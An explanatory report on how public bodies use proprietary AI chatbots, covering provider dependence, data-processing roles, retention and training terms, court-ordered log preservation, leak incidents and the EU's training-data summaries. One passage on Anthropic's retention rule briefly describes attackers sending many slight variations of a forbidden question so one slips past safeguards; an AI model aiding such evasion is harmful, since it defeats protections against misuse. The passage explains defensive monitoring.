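# Government use of proprietary AI chatbots: dependence on the provider and the handling of official data

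## How does a chatbot service reach a government office, and who controls each part of it?

A proprietary AI chatbot answers questions and drafts text with a model that a private company owns. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, which runs largely on other companies' models. Civil servants use these products to summarise reports, draft emails, translate, write code and look for similar legal cases. The text they enter usually goes to computers that their employer neither owns nor operates.

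This arrangement raises concerns about dependence and data handling. An office that has organised its work around one company's model may find it hard to leave, and the company may change or withdraw the service. Official files also contain information that the state has a duty to protect. The two concerns are linked because the company that runs the model usually also holds the record of what officials typed into it, and writes the terms for both. The harder it would be for an office to leave, the less it can press the company to handle its data better.

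### How widely public bodies use them

Makridis's Gallup report, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, found that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 28% in mid-2024. About half of those users, 21% of all public-sector employees, used it daily or several times a week. The survey reached 22,368 employed adults between 30 October and 13 November, only some of them public employees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the national population, so its figures are more reliable than most in this field. However, they rely on self-reports and cover AI of every kind, not only chatbots.

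More than three quarters of the large US federal agencies gave 10,000 or more employees access to at least one major chatbot in 2025, according to Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the White House office that oversees the agencies). He gave the figure at a conference, FedScoop reported in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It is based on agencies' reports to OMB and counts people who have access, whether or not they use it.

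The 3,611 AI "use cases" that 56 agencies listed for 2025, a number journalists quote more often, are a poor guide to chatbot use. The list covers every kind of AI but leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and only 102 entries involve a version of Copilot, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of the entries, 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Some of the list's growth also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began to report research projects it had previously left out.

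The survey evidence for Europe is older. In early 2024, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that 30% of the public managers it surveyed were using ChatGPT or something similar (cited in Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026, *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*). The share is probably much higher now.

### What a language model is, and why the text has to travel

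Each of these products runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes how such a model is trained. The developer first has the model guess next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, most of them from the internet. It then trains the model further on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and finally adjusts it towards human preferences and safety requirements. The result is a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters.

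To answer a question, the software cuts the text into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts them into lists of numbers. The model processes all of these lists together and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the software picks tokens partly by chance, the same question can produce different answers.

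A model must receive the whole text it is asked to work on. An official who wants a summary of a ten-page letter must therefore send all ten pages to wherever the model runs, and a follow-up question normally sends the earlier conversation through the model again.

Few offices could run a leading model themselves. The largest systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, and developers train them on networks of thousands of specialised chips, as the UK Government (2025) explains in its AI playbook for civil servants. Answering questions takes far less hardware than training, but a trillion parameters at one byte each fill about a terabyte of fast memory, and an ordinary office laptop has perhaps a sixtieth of that. The companies that own the leading models also mostly keep the parameters to themselves and sell access. Some developers publish theirs, and an agency with suitable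 servers can run these "open-weight" models itself.

An official who uses a chatbot sends the service more than the typed question. The prompt is everything the model receives, including attached documents and instructions that the service's operator adds without showing the user. The service also records usage data, such as the account, the time, the device, the length of the exchange and any alert from a safety filter. Below, "logs" means stored copies of the prompts, the answers and the usage data. Services keep logs for different lengths of time.

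Often more than one company is involved in producing a chatbot's answer. The model provider trains the model and sets the terms for its use. The hosting provider owns the servers that run the model and is frequently a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies (chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google).

### Four routes into the office

Officials reach a model in four main ways, and control is divided differently in each.

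| Route | Who trains the model | Who hosts it | Who holds the logs | Who writes the terms | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal consumer account | Model provider | Model provider, on its own or rented servers | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |
| Enterprise or government web workspace | Model provider | Model provider, on its own or rented servers; sometimes a government platform | Whoever runs the workspace, under settings the agency chooses | Whoever runs the workspace | Model provider; the agency picks from what is on offer |
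| API called by the agency's software | Model provider | Model provider or a hyperscaler | The agency, plus whatever the host keeps | Whoever sells the access | The agency, among versions still on sale |
| Assistant in an office suite | One or more model providers | Suite vendor or its subcontractor | Suite vendor, in the agency's account | Suite vendor | Suite vendor; the agency can switch some models on or off |

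An official who uses a personal account signs up as a private individual. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to its services for individuals, and the user enters the contract by accepting the terms or starting to use the service. The employer is not a party to the contract and cannot see the logs. Researchers call this "shadow use" when it happens without approval. Mikalef and colleagues interviewed 31 people in eight European administrations between March and November 2025 and repeatedly heard about shadow use. Some administrations offered no official tool. In others, staff found the official tool weaker than the commercial one and switched between the two. One data scientist suspected that this grey-area use was "very significant". The interviewees were already involved in AI projects, so their accounts are better evidence of why shadow use happens than of how common it is.

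With an enterprise workspace, the agency signs the contract and manages the accounts. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the customer is also responsible for settings such as retention periods. A government can also run its own platform for using several providers' models. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, launched USAi in August 2025 to give staff access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under one agreement. According to *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, by the campaign group Privacy International, the GSA manages the cloud infrastructure, with the stated aim of keeping agency data out of the companies' training. Privacy International is wary of such assurances and complains that governments have published little about how these tools protect people's data.

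In the third route, the agency uses its own software instead of a ready-made chat page. The software sends text to a model and receives the answer through an application programming interface (API). The British government's Consult tool, which sorts responses to public consultations, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Germany's development ministry has built an internal assistant in a closed environment that hosts GPT models and controls who can access which data. With this route, the agency writes the hidden instructions, keeps its own logs and can, in principle, replace one model with another without retraining its staff. It may buy access from the model provider or from a large cloud company that resells the model, and the seller's terms apply. However, interviewees told Mikalef and colleagues that they could do much less with internal systems than with commercial ones, partly because of the safeguards.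 As a result, some users may go back to open commercial tools.

An agency that uses an assistant in its office suite has the least to build, but it leaves the most decisions to the vendor. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, works inside programs such as Word and Excel. Until January 2026, a customer who wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models there had to accept Anthropic's own terms. Microsoft then made Anthropic its subcontractor, put Claude under Microsoft's terms and switched it on by default for most commercial customers. It left Claude off by default in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries, including Switzerland. Claude was also outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within the region. Customers in the US government clouds could not use Claude.

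A separate setting followed for Excel and PowerPoint, with Word due in the summer. Microsoft turned it on by default for European organisations that opened their accounts after 25 March 2026, although the processing still happens outside the EU Data Boundary. Administrators can change the setting, and Microsoft encourages them to check it. Fourie and colleagues warn of tools "enabled by default and governed by terms that can change without notice". Only the first half of that warning fits here, because Microsoft announced these changes. However, an office that missed the announcement could end up sending text to a new company in a new place without having decided to.

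### Controller, processor, sub-processor

Under European and Swiss data-protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is a company the processor brings in to help.

Suppose a taxpayer writes to ask for more time to pay and explains that she has been off work with cancer. A clerk at the tax office pastes the letter into the office's ChatGPT Enterprise workspace and asks for a three-line summary. The tax office is the controller because it collected the letter and chose to have it summarised this way. OpenAI is the processor. An office in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) contracts with OpenAI Ireland.

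OpenAI may use the letter only on the office's instructions, unless a law that binds OpenAI requires otherwise. The contract defines those instructions as the addendum itself, the main agreement and whatever the office has selected in the service's settings, so OpenAI drafted most of them even though they formally come from the office. The addendum also assumes that customers will send no sensitive data "unless the user includes it unexpectedly in unstructured data". A diagnosis mentioned in a letter about tax would fit that exception.

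OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), as of 9 July, lists six companies that supply cloud infrastructure for ChatGPT Enterprise, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft's entry covers 23 countries. TaskUs, a contractor working in the Philippines, provides customer support and would see the letter only if the office chose to share it in a support case. If the office had sent the letter through the API instead and OpenAI's filters had flagged it, OpenAI could have passed a sample to TaskUs or another contractor for review.

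OpenAI can add companies to this list. The tax office has 30 days to object, and if the two sides find no solution within 30 days of the objection, either may end the contract, with a refund of fees paid in advance. If they can't agree, the office can therefore keep a new company from handling the letter only by ending the contract.

If the clerk had used a personal account, the roles would have been different, because under OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), OpenAI Ireland is the controller for consumer users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The processing addendum is part of the business agreement and would not have applied, so the tax office would have had no contract under which to give OpenAI instructions about the letter or demand its deletion.

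## What happens to the text an official types in?

The taxpayer's letter in the example above is about 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens. The model uses it for a few seconds to write a three-line summary. Copies can last much longer, depending on the product the clerk uses, the settings her office has chosen and, increasingly, the model that answers.

### The path of one letter

The clerk's computer encrypts the letter before sending it, which protects the text on the way. The service then has to decrypt it, because the model works on readable text. Sometimes another company decrypts it. For API requests sent to its US or European addresses, OpenAI has Cloudflare, a network company, decrypt the traffic inside the chosen region.

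According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot Chat can pick a few words out of a prompt and send them to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, if web search is on. In Microsoft's example, a user mentions a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its finances. Bing receives "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", but no mention of the acquisition and no name for the user or the organisation. A prosecutor who asked about a firm under investigation could expose the firm's name in the same way, though Bing would not receive the name of the prosecutor's office.

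For these searches, Microsoft acts as an independent controller rather than as the office's processor, and the queries leave its EU Data Boundary. Users can see the exact queries below the answer for 24 hours, except in the Copilot pane inside Word or PowerPoint.

The model then summarizes the letter, and its parameters do not change. Microsoft calls the OpenAI models it hosts "stateless", meaning that no prompts or answers stay in them. Outside the model, providers often cache the numbers it has calculated from a text, so that a second question about the same letter costs less. OpenAI may keep this cache, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, even for customers with its strictest privacy setting. According to its *API and data retention*, Anthropic holds its cache in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires.

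Most chat products also save the conversation so the user can return to it. Copilot Chat stores the prompt and the answer in the office's own account on Exchange, Microsoft's email system, before the clerk sees the answer. The office decides how long to keep this log and can search it for an audit or a lawsuit. In Claude Enterprise, Anthropic keeps chats until someone deletes them. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, the account's owners can instead set a fixed retention period that starts at the last activity.

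Default retention periods can be long. When staff run sessions on their own computers with Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for longer office tasks, Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set another limit. Long retention is not necessarily a fault, because public bodies often have to keep records of their work. Copies that the office cannot see or delete are a harder problem.

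Providers may store the text an official types in so they can monitor for abuse. They run classifiers, programs that flag suspicious text, to catch people who use the models for fraud, hacking or weapons development. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. These logs can contain the prompt, the answer and the classifier's result. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

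The provider's employees may read what an official types in. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which sells access to OpenAI's models, software reviews suspicious text first, and Microsoft employees then review it "as necessary". They need a manager's approval and can open only text that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. If a customer runs the model in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too. OpenAI does not receive the text. A letter about a tax debt is unlikely to be flagged, but a police report, a child-protection file or a description of a computer attack is more likely to be. Monitoring therefore probably most affects the offices with the most sensitive files.

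Whether text an official types in can be used to train a future model depends mainly on the type of account. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer has opted in, and it makes the same default promise for its business products. Its consumer terms allow training unless the user switches it off. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user's setting allows it. In that case, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it may keep the text, with identifying details removed, for up to five years. Switching the setting off later stops future use but does not remove the text from models already trained.

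If a clerk clicks "thumbs down" because a chatbot's summary got the dates wrong, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. This also applies to business accounts, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

When an official deletes a Claude chat, it disappears from the chat history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. This does not apply to text that Anthropic keeps because of a suspected violation of its rules. If the contract permits, Anthropic may also anonymise an organisation's data for research and keep the anonymised data for longer.

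### The four routes compared

The table gives the main terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft published as of early December 2026.

| Route | Product | Who keeps the text | How long, and why | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | Claude Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for training | If the user's setting allows it |
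| Enterprise workspace | Claude Enterprise | Anthropic | Until someone deletes the chat or the customer's chosen period ends, so that users can return to it | Only with the customer's permission |
| API | OpenAI | OpenAI | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring; stored files and conversations until deletion | Only if the customer opts in |
| API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Up to 30 days for most models; at least 30 days for the most capable ones, for safety monitoring | Only with the customer's permission |
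| API | OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure | Microsoft | Flagged samples for human review, with no period given in its data-privacy terms | Only with the customer's permission |
| Office suite | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Microsoft, in the agency's account | As the agency's retention policy sets, for audits and legal searches | No |
| Office suite | Claude Fable 5 inside Copilot | Anthropic | 30 days, for safety monitoring | Only with the customer's permission |

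In every row where Anthropic keeps the text, a flagged conversation falls under a longer limit of two years.

In 2025, Google's terms for the paid Gemini API barred the company from using prompts to improve its products and allowed it to keep logs for 55 days to detect abuse. For personal Gemini accounts, Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and kept chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. The French provider Mistral kept API text for 30 days to monitor for abuse, but offered to waive this on request.

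How long a provider keeps the text, and what rights it has over it, depend more on whether the account is personal or business than on which company runs the chatbot. An official who pastes a letter into a personal account because the approved tool is slower usually lets the provider keep the text longer and gives it more rights over it.

### What "zero data retention" leaves out

Under zero data retention, the strictest setting available, the provider stores neither the prompt nor the answer after responding. An agency has to apply for it, and the provider decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also offers a less strict setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps the customer's text out of the abuse logs but lets features that save conversations work as usual.

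The setting is available mainly through the API. Anthropic excludes the ordinary chat windows of Claude Team and Claude Enterprise, as well as Claude for Excel. A clerk typing into one of those chat windows therefore can't use the setting, but her office could use it for software it wrote itself.

Even when a provider has agreed not to retain an agency's data, the agreement does not cover features that have to store it. If the office's software uploads a letter as a file, OpenAI keeps the file until someone deletes it or a preset expiry date passes. If the office sends thousands of letters for bulk processing, Anthropic keeps them for 29 days. Neither company treats this as a breach. Anthropic does not block such requests, and regards them as the customer's choice to step outside the agreement for that data. A programmer who picks one of these features can therefore remove a protection the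 agency negotiated, without any on-screen warning.

Safety systems create a second exception. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even under zero data retention. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for manual review, whatever the customer's settings. That could affect a police unit that uses a chatbot to sort evidence. Both companies also keep data when the law requires it.

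The newest exception dates from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models (Fable and Mythos from version 5 onwards). An organisation with zero data retention can use these models by turning on storage in one separate workspace, while its other workspaces keep zero retention.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company has to keep prompts for a while because some attacks show up only when many requests are compared. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, each of which looks fairly harmless by itself, in the hope that one gets through. A spying campaign may spread its work over many sessions. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can see it through a controlled process,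 for instance after a flag. A log they cannot alter records each access.

This is a serious argument, since these models can do real damage when used for hacking. But it means asking an agency that has never misused them to accept storage of its files because other customers might. Many organisations refused. Microsoft left Fable 5 out of the models it offered its own employees while its lawyers examined the rule, according to Techzine, which cited The Verge.

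Anthropic then partly relaxed its retention rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company had talked to more than 100 business customers, many of whom found the models difficult to use under the rule. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30 days as the default. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, but only for a limited time, and Anthropic may change or withdraw the offer. It plans to replace the offer with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which monitoring data can be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls.

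OpenAI is moving the same way with Private Safety Processing, which runs automated monitoring while the customer controls the storage. However, it reserves the right to exclude a model from zero data retention for a particular customer, with advance written notice. Under one form of exclusion, OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs that its staff do not read unless the law requires it. Under the other, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep flagged text and have people review it. A public body that has zero data retention therefore can't assume that it will apply to models released later.

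### The retention setting inside Copilot

These rules apply even to officials who have never dealt with Anthropic, because Microsoft offers Anthropic's models inside Copilot. Stefan Kellenberger reported in Cyberdine Systems' *Copilot* (September 2026), an article on a Swiss hosting firm's website, that Microsoft's contract does not cover customer data sent to some of these models. He also reported that the data can be kept for up to seven years.

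The companies' own documentation largely supports his account. Microsoft has a category called "Preview models with Data Retention", and gives Claude Fable 5 as an example. For these models, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, Anthropic is an independent processor under its own commercial terms and data-protection addendum. Microsoft states that the provider, "not Microsoft, controls how data is stored and processed". The data may also leave the region where the organisation normally keeps it.

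The seven-year limit applies only to classification scores, which record how Anthropic's safety system rated a conversation. Anthropic deletes ordinary prompts to these models and their answers after 30 days, but it may keep the text of a conversation that its systems flag as a violation of its usage policy for up to two years. Kellenberger's article draws the same distinction, but a reader who sees only its summary could easily conclude that Anthropic may store a citizen's letter until 2033.

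Microsoft leaves the models in this category off by default in every region, and an administrator has to turn them on. It also advises customers to limit preview models to test groups and not use them for everyday work. The risk is that, once the models are on, staff keep using the same Copilot while their text goes to another company under a different contract, and the office's data-protection records may still list only Microsoft.

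Microsoft says the word "preview" describes how finished a model is, not how it handles data, so an administrator cannot use the label to spot a change in data handling. Some preview models run entirely within Microsoft under its usual terms.

### Why a contract does not settle the matter

Contract terms can change quickly, as they did for Claude in Copilot. Microsoft brought Claude under its own contract in January 2026 and permanently closed the old route through Anthropic's terms on 1 May. When Fable 5 arrived on 9 June, Anthropic became an independent processor again, but only for that class of model. An accurate data-protection assessment written in February would have been out of date by the summer.

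In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) noted that Microsoft's privacy page for OpenAI models had once promised storage for "up to thirty (30) days" but no longer gave a figure, and asked whether the limit still applied. The current version covers who may review the text and where Microsoft stores it, but still gives no number of days. Microsoft's list of changes for November 2024 includes new AI review of prompts but not the removal of the 30-day figure.

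Another difficulty is that several companies sell the same model, and the data processor depends on which version an agency buys. If an agency buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon processes the data. If it buys "Claude Platform on AWS", also from Amazon's cloud, Anthropic does. Google's cloud sells a "Google managed" and an "Anthropic managed" version, with the same split. In Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models, Anthropic processes the data although Microsoft handles the billing. Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, a post on the same forum, asked what Anthropic keeps in that last case and whose terms decide it. Anthropic's documentation answers this, since its API rules also cover Foundry, but Meyer had been looking in Microsoft's documentation.

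Add-ons can send what an official types to additional services. Microsoft states that its data-protection addendum does not apply when an agency's software in Foundry uses Bing to look things up, and that the data then leaves the region the customer chose. If an agency connects another company's tool to a chatbot, that company keeps data under its own policies.

Anthropic's statements about data retention can be hard to reconcile. It says in one place that it deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, and in another that it does not retain them by default except for Covered Models. Both can be true if it often deletes the text immediately, but a data-protection officer would still want the contract to state how long the text is kept.

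Governments can set their own rules, but these help only if they are specific. The US budget office tells agencies to let vendors collect and keep data only when this is "reasonably necessary" for the contract. As Quartz's *ChatGPT and Claude are entering the U.S. government. Should we be concerned?* (2025) points out, a chatbot is useful only if officials give it data, so most uses could meet that test. A fixed limit on the number of days a vendor may keep data would be stricter.

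### When a court overrides deletion

A court can stop a provider from deleting text. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence by deleting chats, because people who had used ChatGPT to read articles without paying might well erase their conversations. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

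The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or API customers with zero data retention. So it covered the chats of a small public office on the Team plan, even though the office had a business contract with OpenAI. It also covered an agency that had built its own tool on the API, unless the agency had obtained zero data retention.

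OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving chats from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from 20 million ChatGPT conversations and give them to the publishers' lawyers. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample covers consumer accounts from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes Enterprise, Team and API customers. A protective order limits who may read the conversations. Removing names helps, but a letter that mentions an illness, a small employer and a tax debt could still identify someone. If an official pasted such a letter into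 a personal account in 2023, it could be in the sample, and neither the official's employer nor the taxpayer would know.

The case strongly supports zero data retention, despite its gaps, because a court can't order a company to preserve text it never stored. It is less clear that enterprise contracts gave the same protection. The order didn't cover them because the judge excluded them, and another court could decide differently.

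### Cases in which official text got out

Known exposures so far have resulted more from staff actions and settings than from providers breaking their commitments. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, the Australian state's disaster recovery agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without permission. Its more than 12,000 rows included names, addresses, contact details and some health information of people who had applied to a programme for homeowners in flood areas. The authority disclosed the upload in October 2025, estimated that it could affect up to 3,000 people, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had made the data public. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT reproduced the text in an answer to another user. However, the authority had lost control of the data, and it took more than six months to tell those affected.

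A second case involved Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that advises other agencies on security. Politico reported in January 2026, citing officials at the Department of Homeland Security, that in the summer of 2025 he had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT instead of using an approved tool. The documents were not classified, but the uploads set off automatic security warnings. CISA confirmed that he had used ChatGPT and said that he had a temporary exception from the department's block, and that his use was short and limited. It is not publicly known whether the uploads did any harm.

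The third case involved an approved tool. Early in 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a fault had let Copilot Chat summarise emails in users' Drafts and Sent folders that carried a confidentiality label, although customers had set rules to prevent this. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already entitled to see, and there is no sign that the emails reached outsiders. But the fault let the model process confidential text, and an office that relied on labels to keep such text out of Copilot could not have discovered the failure from its settings.

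### What an agency can check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all promise not to train general models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, many customers suspected it was a way to collect training material. The company replied that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". There are good reasons to take this seriously. The promise is in the contracts, and breaking it would expose the company to lawsuits and the loss of its most profitable customers. The protests over Fable 5 also led Anthropic to change its policy within three months.

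An agency can check some related facts itself. On Microsoft's Azure, a customer who has obtained an exemption from human review can look up the "ContentLogging" property, which is "false" if storage for abuse monitoring is off and doesn't appear otherwise. On Anthropic's API, a request to Claude Fable 5 from an account without data retention returns an error, so a single test request shows which setting is active. Eligible customers can also get logs of access by Anthropic's staff and hold the encryption keys themselves.

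These checks show only what the provider's system reports about its own configuration, so they do not prove that no other copy exists. OpenAI says independent auditors test its security, and an agency can ask for their reports, but an auditor who examines access controls may not have traced what data went into a training run.

Testing the model does not settle whether it was trained on an official's text either. If the office asked next year's model about the taxpayer's letter, the model would almost certainly fail to reproduce it, but that would prove very little, because language models seldom repeat a text that appeared only once in their training data. Officials ask about training more often than anything else, and a public body has a contractual promise and some reasons to believe it, but no test of its own. The arrangements that keep monitoring data in the customer's own storage would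 help with retention, since the office could see what exists and delete it, but they would not show whether the text had been used for training.

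## What can an agency find out about a model's training data, and why does it matter?

Training data are everything a developer uses to set a model's parameters. They include web pages, books, computer code, archives bought from publishers, exercises written by paid specialists, text generated by other models and sometimes users' own chats. For most questions about the data, an agency depends on what the provider chooses or is required to publish.

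### What a public buyer might need to know

The origin of the data matters mainly for legal reasons. Authors can sue a developer that copied their books without permission, and regulators can act against one that collected personal data without a legal basis. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. An agency that uses the model is rarely the target of such cases, but it could lose a tool it relies on. It would therefore want to know where the data came from, how much of it was about identifiable people and which works the developer had licensed.

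A model trained on little Maltese, Irish or Romansh will probably write those languages worse than English, which matters to an office that has to answer citizens in them. The model can't take account of laws passed after its cut-off date, when the developer stopped collecting data, unless someone puts them in the prompt. Developers also filter out spam, illegal material and some personal details before training, and a crude filter can remove dialect or minority groups' own writing about themselves. The model then learns about those groups mostly from other people's descriptions.

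An office can check much of this second group without the provider's help. For example, it can have the model answer 200 old letters in Romansh and ask a native speaker to mark the answers. This would be more informative than any published percentage of Romansh text in the training data. Such tests can't show whether the developer obtained its data lawfully, so disclosure matters most for that question.

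European authorities also generally have to give reasons for their decisions. This duty depends less on access to training data than it may seem, although critics sometimes argue that secret training data make it impossible to fulfil. If a tax office refuses a taxpayer more time to pay, it has to explain which facts in her file and which rule led to the refusal. A complete list of the model's training texts would not explain why the model recommended refusal, because nobody can trace an ordinary answer back to particular documents. An office that copies the recommendation without finding its own reasons fails in its duty even if the developer has published everything.

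### What companies disclose voluntarily

Researchers at Stanford and other universities regularly score AI companies on how much they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. The data indicators include the five largest sources of licensed data, the mix of languages, and whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset from the description. The team asked companies to report on their own practices and collected the information itself for six that did not, including Anthropic and Mistral.

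The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Mistral, which many European governments see as the local alternative, lost 37 points in a year and fell into the bottom group. The average may have dropped partly because the team rewrote many of the indicators for 2025.

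Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. They scored poorly on disclosing how they acquired data and what it contained, and had been similarly opaque about copyright, licences and personal data in 2023 and 2024. The index gives points for publishing a practice, whether or not the practice is good, and companies that put more effort into their reports score higher. Still, IBM's result suggests that a commercial developer can publish far more than most do, so trade secrecy at best partly explains why the others publish so little.

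### The EU's compulsory summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, even if the model is open-weight. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, has been able to demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

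The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that providers must fill in. They have to:

- choose one of three size bands for each type of content, the top one for text being more than 10 trillion tokens
- describe the languages covered and give the latest date of collection
- name every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type
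- name their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken (smaller companies list fewer)
- state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models
- describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content

The Commission left much out of the summary to protect trade secrets. Providers need not give the proportions of their sources, identify individual works or name their licensing partners. They have to name private datasets obtained from others only if these are already publicly known. The form has no field for the amount of personal data. The AI Office will not check whether a particular work was used. The Commission notes that the summary does not replace the information providers owe people under data-protection law. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, from Open Future,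 a campaign group that had proposed its own template, criticises the Commission for replacing precise figures with broad ranges.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found no such summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They could assess only five documents, using 242 criteria that they had weighted themselves. Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model, scored highest. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, though Microsoft had not labelled its document as the compulsory summary. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all laws on personal information.

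The prospect of fines appears to have helped. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. After enforcement began, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have had a summary but apparently did not. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so an agency may find a summary for one model but not for another from the same provider. The lab reports, citing the news site Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

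The lab grades each summary for transparency, which covers clarity and completeness, and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 C and D+, Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C, and Mistral Large 3 C for both. Small and openly documented models took most of the top places. The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, so a high grade does not show that the provider acquired its data lawfully or that the model works well.

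OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what an agency gets in practice.

| Question | What OpenAI published | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; categories of crawled sites, such as legal and government resources; unnamed private datasets | Which websites and private datasets, and how much came from each |
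| Personal data | Filtering to reduce it; chats of individual ChatGPT and Codex users, subject to their settings | How much is left after filtering |
| Copyright | Partnerships with unnamed third parties; a crawler designed to obey opt-out signals on websites | Which works, and on what terms |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU official languages | The share of any one language |
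| Cut-off date | Some data collected "no later than 6 August 2026" | How much recent material there is |
| Filtering | Screening for quality, safety and illegal content | What the filters removed |

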